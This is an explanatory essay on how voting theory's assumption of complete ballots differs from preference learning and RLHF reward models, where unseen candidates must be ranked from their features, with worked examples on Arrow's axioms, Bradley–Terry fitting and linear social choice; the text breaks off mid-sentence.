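# Why voting theory needs every candidate on the ballot, and what changes when preferences are learned from features

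## How does an election differ from a set of preference judgements?

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one collective decision. Elections are its standard case, and the part that deals with them is often called voting theory. The Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda worked on its problems in eighteenth-century France, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave the subject its modern form in 1951. Preference learning is a younger field within machine learning. It also starts from people's statements that they prefer one thing to another, but it produces a scoring function, which its builders want to use on things that nobody has judged.

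In a textbook election every voter ranks every candidate. In preference learning the judgements cover only some of the candidates, and each person may contribute no more than one or two of them. "Candidate" here means anything that a group can choose or score: a person standing for mayor, a policy, a patient waiting for a kidney, an answer from a chatbot. (Many authors write "alternative" for the same thing.)

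### An election with three voters

Three voters rank three candidates, A, B and C, from best to worst. Voter 1 ranks them A, B, C, voter 2 ranks them B, A, C, and voter 3 ranks them A, C, B. Each ranking is complete, meaning it includes every candidate. The list of all the voters' rankings is the profile. An aggregation rule is a function that assigns a collective result to each profile. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* covers both majority voting and a dictatorship, where one fixed person's vote decides the result. Three candidates allow six rankings, so three voters can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles, and a rule that accepts any ballots must assign a result to each.

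Sensible voting rules can produce different orders from the same ballots. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a profile of 23 voters on which three well-known methods produce three different orders. The Borda count awards two points for a first place and one for a second, which gives C, B, A. Instant runoff eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and recounts, which gives A, B, C. Ranked pairs starts from the head-to-head majorities and drops the narrowest when they conflict, which gives B, C, A.

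To choose among rules in a principled way, theorists write down axioms, which are properties that a rule must have on every profile. The word "axiom" is a little misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that Arrow regarded his own conditions as value judgements, and that one can reasonably reject them.

Hardly anyone rejects Pareto optimality, the axiom that if every voter prefers a to b, the output must rank a above b. In the three-voter election, every voter puts A above C, so the axiom excludes the three rankings with C above A and leaves A, B, C; A, C, B; and B, A, C. The voters disagree about the other two pairs, so the axiom doesn't impose an order on either.

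Pairwise majority consistency is more demanding. If a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of candidates, the rule must output that ranking. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and all three prefer A to C. Only the ranking A, B, C agrees with all of these majorities, so the axiom determines the whole ranking.

Some profiles have no such ranking. If the three ballots are A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is Condorcet's cycle from 1785. No ranking can agree with all three majorities, and the voters aren't unanimous on any pair, so a rule may return any ranking without breaking either axiom.

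Ge, Halpern and colleagues point out in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that every standard voting method satisfies Pareto optimality, but only some satisfy pairwise majority consistency. The Borda count fails the second axiom. Suppose three voters rank the candidates A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Majorities favour A over B, A over C and B over C, so the axiom requires the ranking A, B, C. But B gets seven Borda points and A gets six, so the Borda count ranks B first.

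### Judgements on pairs

Preference learning usually begins with people choosing between two candidates rather than ranking all of them. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026), a paper on sequences of collective decisions, draws on a dataset in which 404 people compared pairs of hypothetical patients and chose which one should receive an available kidney. Eight features, some clinical and some behavioural, describe each patient. If each feature could take only five values, there would be 390,625 possible patients and about 76 billion pairs, too many to put on a ballot. A hospital using the answers would care mostly about real future patients, who may have combinations of features that no respondent saw.

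A candidate's feature vector is the list of numbers that describes it. A reward is a function that takes a feature vector and returns one number, higher for better candidates. In the simplest case, it is a weighted sum of the features. Suppose only two features describe a patient, the decades of life a transplant would add and the number of dependants, with weights of 1 and 0.5. If two patients each have one dependant, the one who would gain two decades scores 2.5 and the one who would gain one decade scores 1.5.

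Something must connect such scores with the choices people make, and the usual connection is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance that a person prefers a to b depend on the two rewards r(a) and r(b):

$$\Pr(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

For the two patients the difference in reward is 1, so the probability that a respondent picks the first is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every patient's reward would not change any probability.

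In practice, nobody knows the rewards beforehand, so the analyst infers them from the choices. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure as maximum likelihood, which selects the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable. Equivalently, it selects the reward with the smallest total penalty, where the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability of the person's choice under the model. With the rewards above, a respondent who picks the first patient adds 0.31 to the total, and one who picks the second adds 1.31.

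If two of three respondents prefer the first patient, and no other comparison affects the result, the best fit gives that patient a probability of 2/3, which corresponds to a reward difference of ln 2, or about 0.69. The difference would be the same if one person answered three times and chose the second patient once, so the model doesn't distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency in one person. Ge and colleagues object to this, arguing that maximum likelihood suits people who report a common truth with some error, but that people may also differ because they hold different values. Fitting the model then amounts to choosing between those values, which makes it an aggregation rule even if the analyst thinks of it as statistics.

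The fitted reward can also rank a patient whom no respondent ever compared with anyone, which has no counterpart in the three-voter election. For example, a third patient who would gain one and a half decades and has three dependants scores 3.0 and goes to the top of the list.

Most of the recent literature concerns language models, which developers train with rewards learned from human preferences. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Conitzer and colleagues describe it in three steps. First, people see a prompt with two responses and say which response they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, typically a neural network, to these choices. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards. The classical version, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, also penalises the model for drifting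 too far from its earlier behaviour. During this last step, the language model keeps producing new responses, and the reward model scores them without any further human comparison. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) describes this process as an election in which the annotator is a voter and a prompt together with a response is a candidate. The prompt is part of the candidate because the reward model has to score any response to any prompt, even though annotators only compare responses to the same prompt.

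### Candidates missing from the input

Ge and colleagues identify two differences between this situation and classical social choice, and they consider one of them minor. The minor one is that voting rules return a winner or a ranking, whereas a reward model returns numbers. Sorting the candidates by reward turns those numbers into a ranking.

The serious difference concerns the input. In the classical setting, they write, "all relevant candidates appear in the input preferences". In reward learning, the preferences cover a relatively small set of candidates, which the analyst knows by their features, and the analyst must generalise from that set to all the others. Sorting doesn't solve this, because a candidate needs a score before it can be sorted. For example, the three ballots above contain no information about a fourth candidate D, so no calculation on them can place D if it is only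 a name. If all four candidates have feature vectors, a calculation can at least use those to compare D with A, B and C.

Incomplete ballots are a different and milder problem than unseen candidates. Some elections let voters rank two or three favourites and leave the rest blank, but every candidate is still on the ballot, and normally somebody has ranked each of them. The formal model of Ge and colleagues has no blanks, because each voter ranks all the judged candidates. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that real RLHF data consist of pairwise comparisons and say they use full rankings only to make the exposition cleaner. Filling in every blank among the judged candidates therefore still leaves the unseen ones unranked.

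Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, lay out the comparison more broadly, as four contrasts.

| | Election | Preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| Space of candidates | Finite and known in advance | Infinite but structured; people see only samples from it |
| Input | Ballots from a fixed set of voters, often complete rankings | Comparisons of some pairs, from people who may not represent the population, with no guarantee about who judges what |
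| Output | One winner, or the k best candidates | A reward that scores any candidate, seen or unseen |
| Test of success | Axioms, or distortion | Generalisation: how accurate the reward is, or how well a system trained on it performs, over all possible prompts and responses |

(Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best total utility that the voters could have had and the total utility of what the rule selected.)

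The left-hand column describes the textbook model, and real elections are messier. Still, the contrast in the last row matters in practice, because a reward can do well by one standard and badly by the other. Suppose a test set contains a hundred pairs with equally many comparisons on each, and the reward misorders one pair on which the voters are unanimous. This error lowers its accuracy by one percentage point, but it also means the reward fails Pareto optimality outright. Dai and Fleisig observe that RLHF research has concentrated almost exclusively on extending preferences to new outputs and has neglected how to combine them when people disagree. However, they do not think the axioms can be applied to preference learning unchanged, because one must first specify whether an axiom covers all candidates and voters or only those in the training data.

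### Which candidates people judge, and which people judge them

Unlike an election, a set of preference judgements can leave out some of the voters, some of the candidates, or both. A pre-election opinion poll asks only a sample of the voters, but it asks them about every candidate. When a family of four has rated twenty films and wants a suggestion for a new one, every voter has taken part, but none of them has rated the film they are looking for. RLHF is missing both voters and candidates. Halpern and colleagues list three directions in which a reward must generalise: from judged responses to unseen responses, from the chosen prompts to unseen prompts, and from the sampled annotators to a wider population. If a candidate is a prompt with its response, the first two directions involve unseen candidates and the third involves unseen voters.

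The remedies also differ. Sampling methods have long been used to address unrepresentative voters, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing from the selection of citizens' assemblies or letting the people whom a system affects elect representatives to give the feedback. Developers have mostly recruited annotators through crowdwork platforms such as Mechanical Turk. None of these methods provides judgements on candidates that nobody has judged. If ten times as many people compared the same hypothetical kidney patients, the hospital would know the public's view of those patients more exactly, but it would still have to infer the public's view of next month's patient from that patient's features. Better features, in turn, would not show how people who were never asked would weigh them.

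Even among the judged candidates, the data may be too sparse to recover a profile. Dai and Fleisig note that each evaluator sees a small share of the candidates and each candidate is seen by a small share of the evaluators. Ge, Halpern and colleagues add in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) that datasets typically do not retain annotators' identities, so the feedback per voter can be a single bit, the answer to one comparison.

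Suppose half of a population ranks three candidates A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half the voters rank them B, C, A and the other half A, C, B. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, so an analyst who gets one comparison from each person cannot tell the populations apart, however many people answer. Yet B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the voters in the second. Any rule that counts first places, such as instant runoff, needs information that these comparisons do not contain.

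Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency need less information. Both depend only on the share of voters who prefer one candidate to the other in each pair, so Nasipuri and colleagues can write them as conditions on a reward r. Pareto optimality requires r(a) to exceed r(b) whenever all voters prefer a to b. Pairwise majority consistency requires this whenever more than half of them do, provided the majorities form no cycle. When each person makes only one comparison, an analyst has to estimate each share from the people who happened to see that pair.

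## Why does voting theory require every candidate to be on the ballot?

If nobody has judged a candidate, we can't estimate from the data what share of voters prefer it to another. Classical voting theory rules out this case by assuming that every voter has ranked every candidate, an assumption that goes back to Kenneth Arrow's first paper on the subject.

### Arrow's list of candidates

Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), modelled collective choice on the consumer of economic theory, who ranks all bundles of goods before learning which ones the budget allows. He begins with a "basic set of alternatives which could conceivably be presented to the chooser", only some of which are available on any given occasion. Before knowing which, the chooser compares every pair and decides whether one alternative is better or the two are equally good. These decisions must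 be transitive, so someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Together they form a complete ranking, possibly with ties. Once the chooser knows the available subset, they pick its highest-ranked member.

Arrow's social welfare function does the same for a group. It takes a complete ranking from each individual and returns a complete ranking for society, which society can use whenever it has to choose. The individual rankings must cover every conceivable option, including those not yet available, so an option that becomes available later already has a place in society's ranking. In the kidney example, each respondent would have ranked every possible patient beforehand, including next month's patients.

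Arrow's candidates have features. In his main application they are states of society, and a full description of one lists how much of each good every person has, how much each person works, and what the community spends on collective activities such as municipal services and statues. He describes the social state as a vector, but his social welfare function takes only people's rankings as input. Arrow acknowledges that this generality has a drawback, since prior knowledge of how people form their rankings would give the analyst more information.

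The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the framework holds both the candidates and the voters fixed, so it doesn't directly cover an office that comes up for election every few years with new candidates. A city can use the Borda count each time, but it has to collect new ballots. For language models, it is hard even to say what the fixed set of candidates would be. Conitzer and colleagues consider two options. They dismiss the first, every possible setting of a network's parameters, as conceptually intractable. They find the second, every possible response to a prompt, useful for thinking about a single prompt but not for generalising to others.

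By Arrow's theorem, no rule that always returns a ranking of a fixed set of more than two candidates can satisfy all four of unrestricted domain, Pareto optimality, independence of irrelevant alternatives and non-dictatorship. (This is the modern list; in 1950 Arrow derived Pareto optimality from other conditions.) Checking any of these conditions except unrestricted domain requires looking up how voters order particular candidates, as does checking two other common axioms, pairwise majority consistency and neutrality.

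| Condition | Requirement | What one must look up |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule returns a result for every possible list of rankings | Nothing in any one profile; the condition settles which profiles can occur |
| Pareto optimality | If every voter ranks a above b, so does the output | Each voter's order of a and b |
| Pairwise majority consistency | If one ranking agrees with every majority, the rule outputs it | The number of voters on each side, for every pair |
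| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If all voters order a and b the same way in two profiles, the two outputs order a and b the same way | Each voter's order of a and b, in both profiles |
| Non-dictatorship | No single voter's strict preferences prevail in every profile | One voter's ranking and the output, across all profiles |
| Neutrality | Renaming candidates on all the ballots renames them in the output and changes nothing else | The whole profile and its renamed copy |

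Some work on language models also assumes complete ballots. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem to human feedback by treating sequences of prompts and responses as the candidates and assuming that each rater has a complete, transitive ranking of all of them. No real dataset contains such rankings, but that does not undermine Mishra's negative conclusion. If a rule that used only part of the rankings met all of Arrow's conditions, it would also be a rule on complete rankings that ignores some of its input. By Arrow's theorem, no such rule exists. Impossibility results therefore carry over from complete ballots to partial ones, as long as raters may hold any ranking at all (linear rewards restrict which rankings are possible). Positive results don't carry over. The proof that the Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality, for instance, uses the position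 of each candidate on each ballot.

### Two electorates with the same ballots

Suppose the three-voter election has a fourth candidate, D, whom nobody has judged. Both of the following electorates fit the ballots.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electorate 1 | D, A, B, C | D, B, A, C | D, A, C, B |
| Electorate 2 | A, B, C, D | B, A, C, D | A, C, B, D |

Deleting D from either row leaves the three original ballots. A rule that takes only those ballots as input must return the same ranking for both electorates. But Pareto optimality requires D to come first for Electorate 1 and last for Electorate 2, so no single ranking can satisfy it for both electorates.

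To prove this in general, let J be the set of judged candidates, c an unseen candidate, and g any rule that takes a profile on J and returns a ranking of J together with c. We can extend the profile by putting c first on every ballot or last on every ballot. Both extensions agree on J, so g has the same input and returns the same ranking. For any judged candidate a, Pareto optimality requires c above a in the first case and a above c in the second, so g violates the axiom in at least one of them.

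The proof assumes nothing about g except what its input is, so more voters, a cleverer rule or more careful judgements on A, B and C wouldn't help. Randomising doesn't help much either. A rule that puts D above A with probability p violates Pareto optimality with probability 1 − p in Electorate 1 and at least p in Electorate 2, so in one of them the probability of a violation is at least a half.

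Pairwise majority consistency gives the same result even when voters are not unanimous about the newcomer, D. Suppose five voters' majorities on the judged candidates form no cycle. If three of the voters would put D first and two would put D last, the axiom requires D at the top. If instead two would put D first and three would put D last, it requires D at the bottom, even though the ballots on the judged candidates can be identical in both cases.

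The argument works only if both electorates are possible. If an analyst had reason to think that D could not come last on every ballot, the contradiction would disappear. That reason would have to come from information outside the ballots, and the classical axioms allow very little use of such information.

### Why judged candidates are no guide to an unseen one

Under unrestricted domain, a voting rule must give a result for every way of completing the ballots. A voter who has ranked A, B and C can place D in any of four positions, so 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 profiles agree with the three ballots. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the axiom concerns the variety of preferences over a given set of candidates, and it can hold even if there are only two. It does not mean that a rule can handle any new candidate, although its name can suggest this.

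Arrow did not always require a voting rule to handle every possible ranking. His 1950 paper requires it to handle only the "admissible" rankings, meaning those that fit what is already known about how people form preferences. He gives the example of two people dividing ten units of each of two goods. He assumes that people care only about their own share and prefer a share with more of one good and no less of the other. In the three divisions he considers, the first person gets 5 and 1 units, 4 and 2, or 3 and 3, and the second person gets the rest. For each person, a division that gives more of one good gives less of the other, so each could rank the three divisions in any order, which Arrow needs for his proof.

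If a fourth division gives the first person 5 and 2, that person must prefer it to the 5-and-1 and 4-and-2 divisions. The second person, who would get 5 and 8, must prefer both of those divisions to it, since they offer 5 and 9 or 6 and 8. Only the comparisons with the 3-and-3 division remain open. An assumption about how preferences depend on an option's contents has therefore settled four of the six comparisons for an option that neither person has ranked. Le Breton and Weymark, in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, survey research on whether Arrow's axioms become consistent when economic restrictions like these replace unrestricted domain. In that research, individuals still rank every option.

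Neutrality prevents inference in a different way. Suppose neither D nor E appears on any ballot. Swapping their names then leaves the ballots unchanged, so a neutral rule's output must also stay the same when D and E swap places. The rule therefore has to tie them. Neutrality is attractive when the candidates are people and the worry is favouritism, but it requires this tie even if E is nearly identical to A, the most popular candidate, and D resembles nobody. Arrow's conditions do not include neutrality, though the usual proof of his theorem derives something close to it: if a group of voters can always get its way on one pair of candidates, it can do so on every pair.

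Independence of irrelevant alternatives allows the output's order of D and A to depend only on how voters order D and A. The ballots don't contain this information, so a rule that satisfies the axiom must order D and A the same way whatever the ballots are. To prove this, take any two profiles on all four candidates. Unrestricted domain allows a third profile in which each voter orders A, B and C as in the first and D and A as in the second. The first and third profiles produce the same ballots, so the rule returns the same output for both. By independence, the outputs for the second and third profiles agree on D and A. The outputs for the first and second therefore agree on that pair too. Arrow calls a rule "imposed" if, for some pair x and y, no set of preferences could make society prefer y to x, and he excludes such rules by a separate condition.

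A pollster who knew that people who prefer A to B nearly always like D would use voters' answers about A and B to predict how D will do. Independence rules out this ordinary way of forecasting preferences, because it treats B as irrelevant to the comparison between A and D.

Abandoning the independence axiom would still leave D without a place, because the two-electorate argument does not use it. There is good reason to weaken the axiom, since according to Conitzer and colleagues, the general lesson of the literature since Arrow is that one has to do so to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on preference learning, gives a weaker version that the Borda count satisfies, under which the outcome may also depend on how many candidates each voter ranks between a and b. But this version needs more information from each ballot, and the ballots don't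 show how voters would rank an unseen candidate against another or how many candidates they would rank between the two.

A welfarist rule can't rank candidates directly by their features. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Arrow's ordinal setting, welfarism makes individual preferences the only basis for the collective ranking, so an option's physical characteristics may count only through people's preferences about it. A rule can't favour a kidney patient for having dependants if no voter cares about dependants. Welfarism doesn't obviously forbid using the number of dependants as evidence of what voters would prefer, but Arrow's framework has no need for such evidence because the rule already has everyone's preferences.

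### A missing comparison and a missing candidate

Voting theorists have studied incomplete ballots since at least the early 2000s. Lang, in *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge* (2020), sorts them by what is missing. On a truncated ballot, the unlisted candidates rank below the listed ones. In what he calls incomplete lists, each voter ranks only the candidates they know, such as the films they have seen. Different voters leave off different films, and an unlisted film could belong anywhere in the voter's order. Lang reserves the term "missing candidates" for the case where all voters have ranked the same candidates and left out the rest. His examples are meeting dates that become possible after a poll has gone out, and job applicants who turn up after the committee has ranked the first batch.

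Konczak and Lang, in *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences* (2005), introduced the standard way of reasoning about incomplete ballots. A necessary winner is a candidate who wins in every complete profile consistent with the voters' stated preferences, and a possible winner is one who wins in at least one such profile. If there is a necessary winner, there is no need to ask voters for more of their preferences.

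One of their examples has four candidates and two groups of voters. The first group has three members, who rank A first and D last but have not compared B with C. The second group has two members, who rank C, B, A in that order but have not judged D. There are 2³ × 4² = 128 ways to complete the ballots. Under plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first places wins, A has three of the five first places in every completion. So A is a necessary winner, and asking the first group about B and C could not change the result.

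Under the Borda count, with 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places, the totals vary.

| Candidate | Lowest total | Highest total | Can win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 11 | Yes |
| B | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| C | 7 | 12 | Yes |
| D | 0 | 6 | No |

B wins, for example, if the first group prefers B to C and the second group puts D third, which gives B ten points against nine each for A and C. D can't win in any completion, because D's best total is below A's worst. So there are three possible winners and no necessary winner.

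The only information about D in this example comes from the three voters who ranked D last. If they had not judged D either, all five voters might put D first, so D would be a possible winner under both rules and A would no longer be a necessary winner under plurality. Leaving B and C uncompared had no such effect on the plurality result. Lang remarks that missing candidates are possible winners under any reasonable voting rule, and the proof is the first of the two electorates above.

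Ballots can still restrict what happens to the judged candidates when a newcomer arrives. In Lang's example, twelve voters give five first places to a, four to b and three to c, with ties going to the earlier letter. A new candidate y then enters. Candidate a can still win, and b can win if two or three of a's supporters move to y. Candidate c can't win, because a would have to lose at least three supporters and b at least two to fall behind c. Those supporters would all go to y, who would then have at least five votes and beat c. The old ballots therefore rule out c, but y could still receive any number of votes from zero to twelve.

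The same example shows why such questions can be hard to compute. Candidate c's best score is 3 and each rival's worst score is 0, so a test that compared these scores one rival at a time would wrongly call c a possible winner. The rivals can't all get their worst scores at once, because votes that leave one candidate must go to another. Konczak and Lang proposed this test for all scoring rules, and later authors corrected them.

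### An uncompared candidate in the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model deals well with missing comparisons by replacing the possible completions with a single best estimate. Suppose two of three people prefer A to B, two of another three prefer B to C, and nobody has compared A with C. Without features, each candidate's reward is a separate unknown number, and the best fit makes r(A) − r(B) and r(B) − r(C) both equal to ln 2. Then r(A) − r(C) is 2 ln 2, or ln 4, so the model predicts that a person would choose A over C with probability 4/5.

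For an unseen candidate there is no such chain to follow. The total penalty that the analyst minimises is

$$L(r) = \sum_{(a,b)} \ln\left(1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}\right)$$

where the sum has one term for each recorded choice of a over b. If nobody has compared D with anyone, r(D) appears in no term, and the derivative of L with respect to r(D) is zero everywhere. For the six choices above, the smallest total penalty is about 3.82 whether r(D) is −100 or 100. Every position for D fits the data equally well, just as all 64 completions agreed with the three ballots.

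Analysts often add a small penalty on the square of each reward to keep the estimates finite. This penalty gives D a reward of zero, but it gives every other unseen candidate zero too, so they all tie, as neutrality would require. It also makes the judged candidates' rewards average zero, so D's reward equals their average, which in the example is also B's reward. D's tie with B comes from the choice of penalty and would be the same whether everyone loved or loathed D.

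Judgments of other candidates affect D's estimated reward only if D's reward depends on something that theirs also depend on. If every reward is a weighted sum of the candidate's features, with the same weights for all candidates, then each choice between A and B affects the estimated weights and therefore D's estimated reward.

### Axioms that add or remove candidates

Some classical axioms concern changes in the set of candidates, which might seem to contradict the claim that the framework keeps it fixed. Arrow defended independence of irrelevant alternatives with the example of a candidate who dies after the votes are in. He argued that the officials should cross that name off every ballot and count the remaining names. Under the Borda count, doing so can change the result. Suppose two voters rank four candidates x, y, z, w and a third ranks them z, w, x, y, with 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for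 the four places. Then x wins with 10 points to 8 for z. If y, whom all three voters rank below x, is crossed off, a recount with 3, 2 and 1 points leaves x and z tied at 7.

The story doesn't quite fit the axiom. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the axiom compares two sets of preferences, whereas in the story a candidate disappears and everyone's preferences naturally stay the same. Still, the officials can cross off a name only because the voters had ranked it. They couldn't add a missing name in the same way, because a fourth candidate could go in any of four places on a ballot that ranks three.

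Independence of clones, which Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987, does deal with adding candidates. Candidate A′ is a clone of A if every voter ranks the two next to each other. In Lang's formulation, a single-winner rule is clone-proof if adding clones of A never changes the winner when another candidate was winning, and always leaves A or one of its clones as the winner when A was winning.

Plurality voting fails this test. If five voters prefer A to B and four prefer B to A, A wins. If a clone, A′, joins the ballot and two of A's five supporters rank it first, B wins with four votes to A's three. The Borda count also fails, but because a clone can help the candidate it resembles. If B′ joins the original ballot instead and all nine voters rank it immediately below B, B beats A by 13 points to 10, although five voters still prefer A to B.

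In both cases the axiom compares two complete profiles, one with the clone and one without. Whether A′ is a clone depends on how every voter ranks it, so ballots that leave A′ out can't establish this. If an analyst knew in advance that A′ was a clone, the old ballots would determine how every voter ranks it against everyone except A and its clones. Calling two candidates clones because their features are close uses a different definition, which doesn't guarantee that voters rank them side by side.

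### Candidates on a line

Spatial models of voting come closer to ranking an unseen candidate, because they give each candidate a position. In 1948 Duncan Black studied voters with single-peaked preferences, which means that the options lie along a line, as tax rates do, and each voter's preference falls steadily on both sides of a favourite point. Black showed that, with an odd number of such voters, majority preferences form no cycle, and the median voter's favourite beats every other option.

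Black's assumption restricts which profiles can occur, but the rule still takes rankings of all the options as input. Although the voters' favourites are enough to find the median, each favourite is the voter's top choice among all the options, including any that a poll leaves out.

If we also know where the forgotten option lies, single-peakedness lets us infer some preferences about it. For example, five voters might have compared tax rates of 10 and 30 per cent, with three preferring 10 and two preferring 30, but never been asked about 20. Under single-peaked preferences, no voter ranks the middle of three options last. The three voters who prefer 10 to 30 must therefore prefer 20 to 30, and the two who prefer 30 to 10 must prefer 20 to 10. So a majority prefers 20 to 30, but we still don't know whether a majority prefers 20 to 10. Even if all five voters preferred 10 to 30, one electorate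 could unanimously rank the rates 20, 10, 30 and another 10, 20, 30, so the two-electorate argument applies again to the pair 10 and 20.

A stronger assumption is that each voter prefers whichever option is nearer to a personal ideal point. Anthony Downs made models of this kind famous in 1957 by using them to explain why two parties move towards the centre. In his elections, voters still choose among all the parties standing, and he uses positions to explain their choices. But an analyst who knew a voter's ideal point could infer the voter's preference about any new option from that option's position.

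Ballots on a few options only partly reveal a voter's ideal point. Under this assumption, a voter who prefers 10 to 30 has an ideal below 20 per cent. A voter whose ideal is 12 would also prefer 10 to 20, while one whose ideal is 18 would prefer 20 to 10, because each prefers the closer rate. To tell these voters apart, the analyst could ask them to compare 10 and 20, or any other pair of rates whose midpoint lies between 12 and 18, such as 5 and 25.

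## How do features let a rule rank candidates nobody judged?

A voter's ideal tax rate determines which of any two rates they prefer. In linear social choice, the model of Ge and colleagues, a short list of weights determines which of any two candidates a voter prefers, and the candidates can have any number of features.

### Candidates as points, voters as weights

Each candidate c has a feature vector x_c of d numbers, which makes it a point in d-dimensional space. Each voter has a voter vector θ, also of d numbers, which the analyst can't observe. The voter's reward for a candidate is the weighted sum of its features, which is the inner product of the two vectors:

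$$r_\theta(c) = \langle \theta, x_c \rangle = \theta_1 x_{c,1} + \dots + \theta_d x_{c,d}$$

The voter ranks the candidates by reward, so they prefer a to b exactly when ⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩ is positive. Their choice depends only on the difference between the two feature vectors, x_a − x_b, which is called the comparison direction.

For any pair of candidates a and b, the voter vectors that give them equal rewards form a line through the origin if there are two features, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane in general. This boundary is at right angles to the comparison direction and separates the vectors of voters who prefer a from those of voters who prefer b. From a voter's stated preference, the analyst can therefore infer which half-space contains that voter's vector, and each further preference can shrink the region where it could be.

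An aggregation rule in this model still receives each voter's ranking of the judged candidates, but it must return a ranking that some weight vector produces. The same weight vector also scores any other candidate whose features are known.

The model thus requires the collective reward to be linear, like the individual ones. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) gives one reason to accept this: if society's utility is a weighted sum of its members' linear utilities, it is linear in the same features. For example, two voters' weights of (1, 0.5) and (1, 0.9) average to (1, 0.7). However, a rule that receives only rankings can't compute this average, because doubling all of one voter's weights changes the average but not that voter's ranking.

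### Two judgements and an unseen patient

Suppose a respondent in the kidney example has judged patients A, B and C, again described by two features, and nobody has judged D.

| Patient | Decades gained | Dependants |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 0 |

The respondent prefers A to B and C to A. If w₁ is their weight on a decade and w₂ their weight on a dependant, the first judgement means w₁ − w₂ > 0, and the second means −w₁ + 3w₂ > 0. Both weights must then be positive, and a dependant counts for more than a third as much as a decade but less than a full decade.

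D's reward exceeds A's by 2w₁ − w₂, which equals two and a half times the first expression plus half the second. Both expressions are positive, so the respondent must prefer D to A. Since they prefer A to B, they must also prefer D to B.

A respondent's ranking of the judged patients doesn't determine whether D or C has the higher reward. D's reward minus C's is 3w₁ − 4w₂, which is 1 for a respondent with weights (1, 0.5) and −0.6 for one with weights (1, 0.9). Both respondents rank the judged patients C, A, B. The analyst would have to ask another question to tell them apart.

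The two-electorate argument no longer works for D and A, because no voter who submits these ballots can rank D below A. It still works for D and C. Suppose everyone in one electorate has the first set of weights and everyone in another has the second. Both electorates submit identical ballots, but Pareto optimality requires ranking D above C for the first and C above D for the second.

The calculation for D and A is an instance of a general rule. As Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, point out, a voter who prefers two comparison directions u and v must also prefer every combination λu + μv in which λ and μ are nonnegative and not both zero:

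$$\langle \theta, \lambda u + \mu v \rangle = \lambda \langle \theta, u \rangle + \mu \langle \theta, v \rangle > 0$$

These combinations form a cone, which can widen as more judgements are added. The converse also holds, by a standard result on linear inequalities. If a direction lies outside the cone, some voter vector fits all the stated preferences but not that direction. A comparison is therefore open exactly when neither its direction nor the opposite one lies in the cone.

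With many features, a computer can check whether a voter's answers settle D over C. Ge and colleagues describe a linear program that looks for a weight vector satisfying r(a) ≥ r(b) + 1 for every stated preference of a over b. (Requiring a gap of 1 does no harm, since one can multiply all the weights by a large number.) The analyst adds the opposite preference, C over D, to the voter's answers and runs the program. If it has no solution, the answers settle D over C.

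Hollender and Kraiczy use the same geometry to extend Pareto optimality from a list of candidates to every comparison direction. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) instead assumes that no feature value or weight is negative. If one patient has more of every feature than another, every voter then gives that patient at least as high a reward, and this is known before anyone has answered a question. Similarly, the two people in Arrow's example always preferred more of both goods.

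Fitting a Bradley–Terry model selects one weight vector, so it gives an answer even where the cone doesn't. Suppose two of three people prefer A to B, and two of another three prefer C to A. The best fit makes both reward differences equal to ln 2, so w₁ = 2 ln 2 and w₂ = ln 2. D's reward then exceeds A's by 3 ln 2 and C's by 2 ln 2, so the model predicts that a person would choose D over A with probability 8/9 and D over C with probability 4/5. Because D is unlike any of the judged patients, the 4/5 depends heavily on the assumption that these two features, with constant weights, explain everyone's choices.

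### Few rankings are feasible

The model can be used to infer preferences about D only because it excludes some rankings. Nasipuri and colleagues illustrate this with three candidates whose single feature equals 0, 1 and 2. A voter who gives the feature a positive weight ranks them from highest to lowest, and one who gives it a negative weight ranks them from lowest to highest. Only two of the six rankings are therefore possible, and no voter can rank the middle candidate first or last.

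Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, counted the feasible rankings exactly. He asked in how many ways an art judge can rank m paintings by a weighted average of d numerical attributes. The answer, Q(m, d), satisfies

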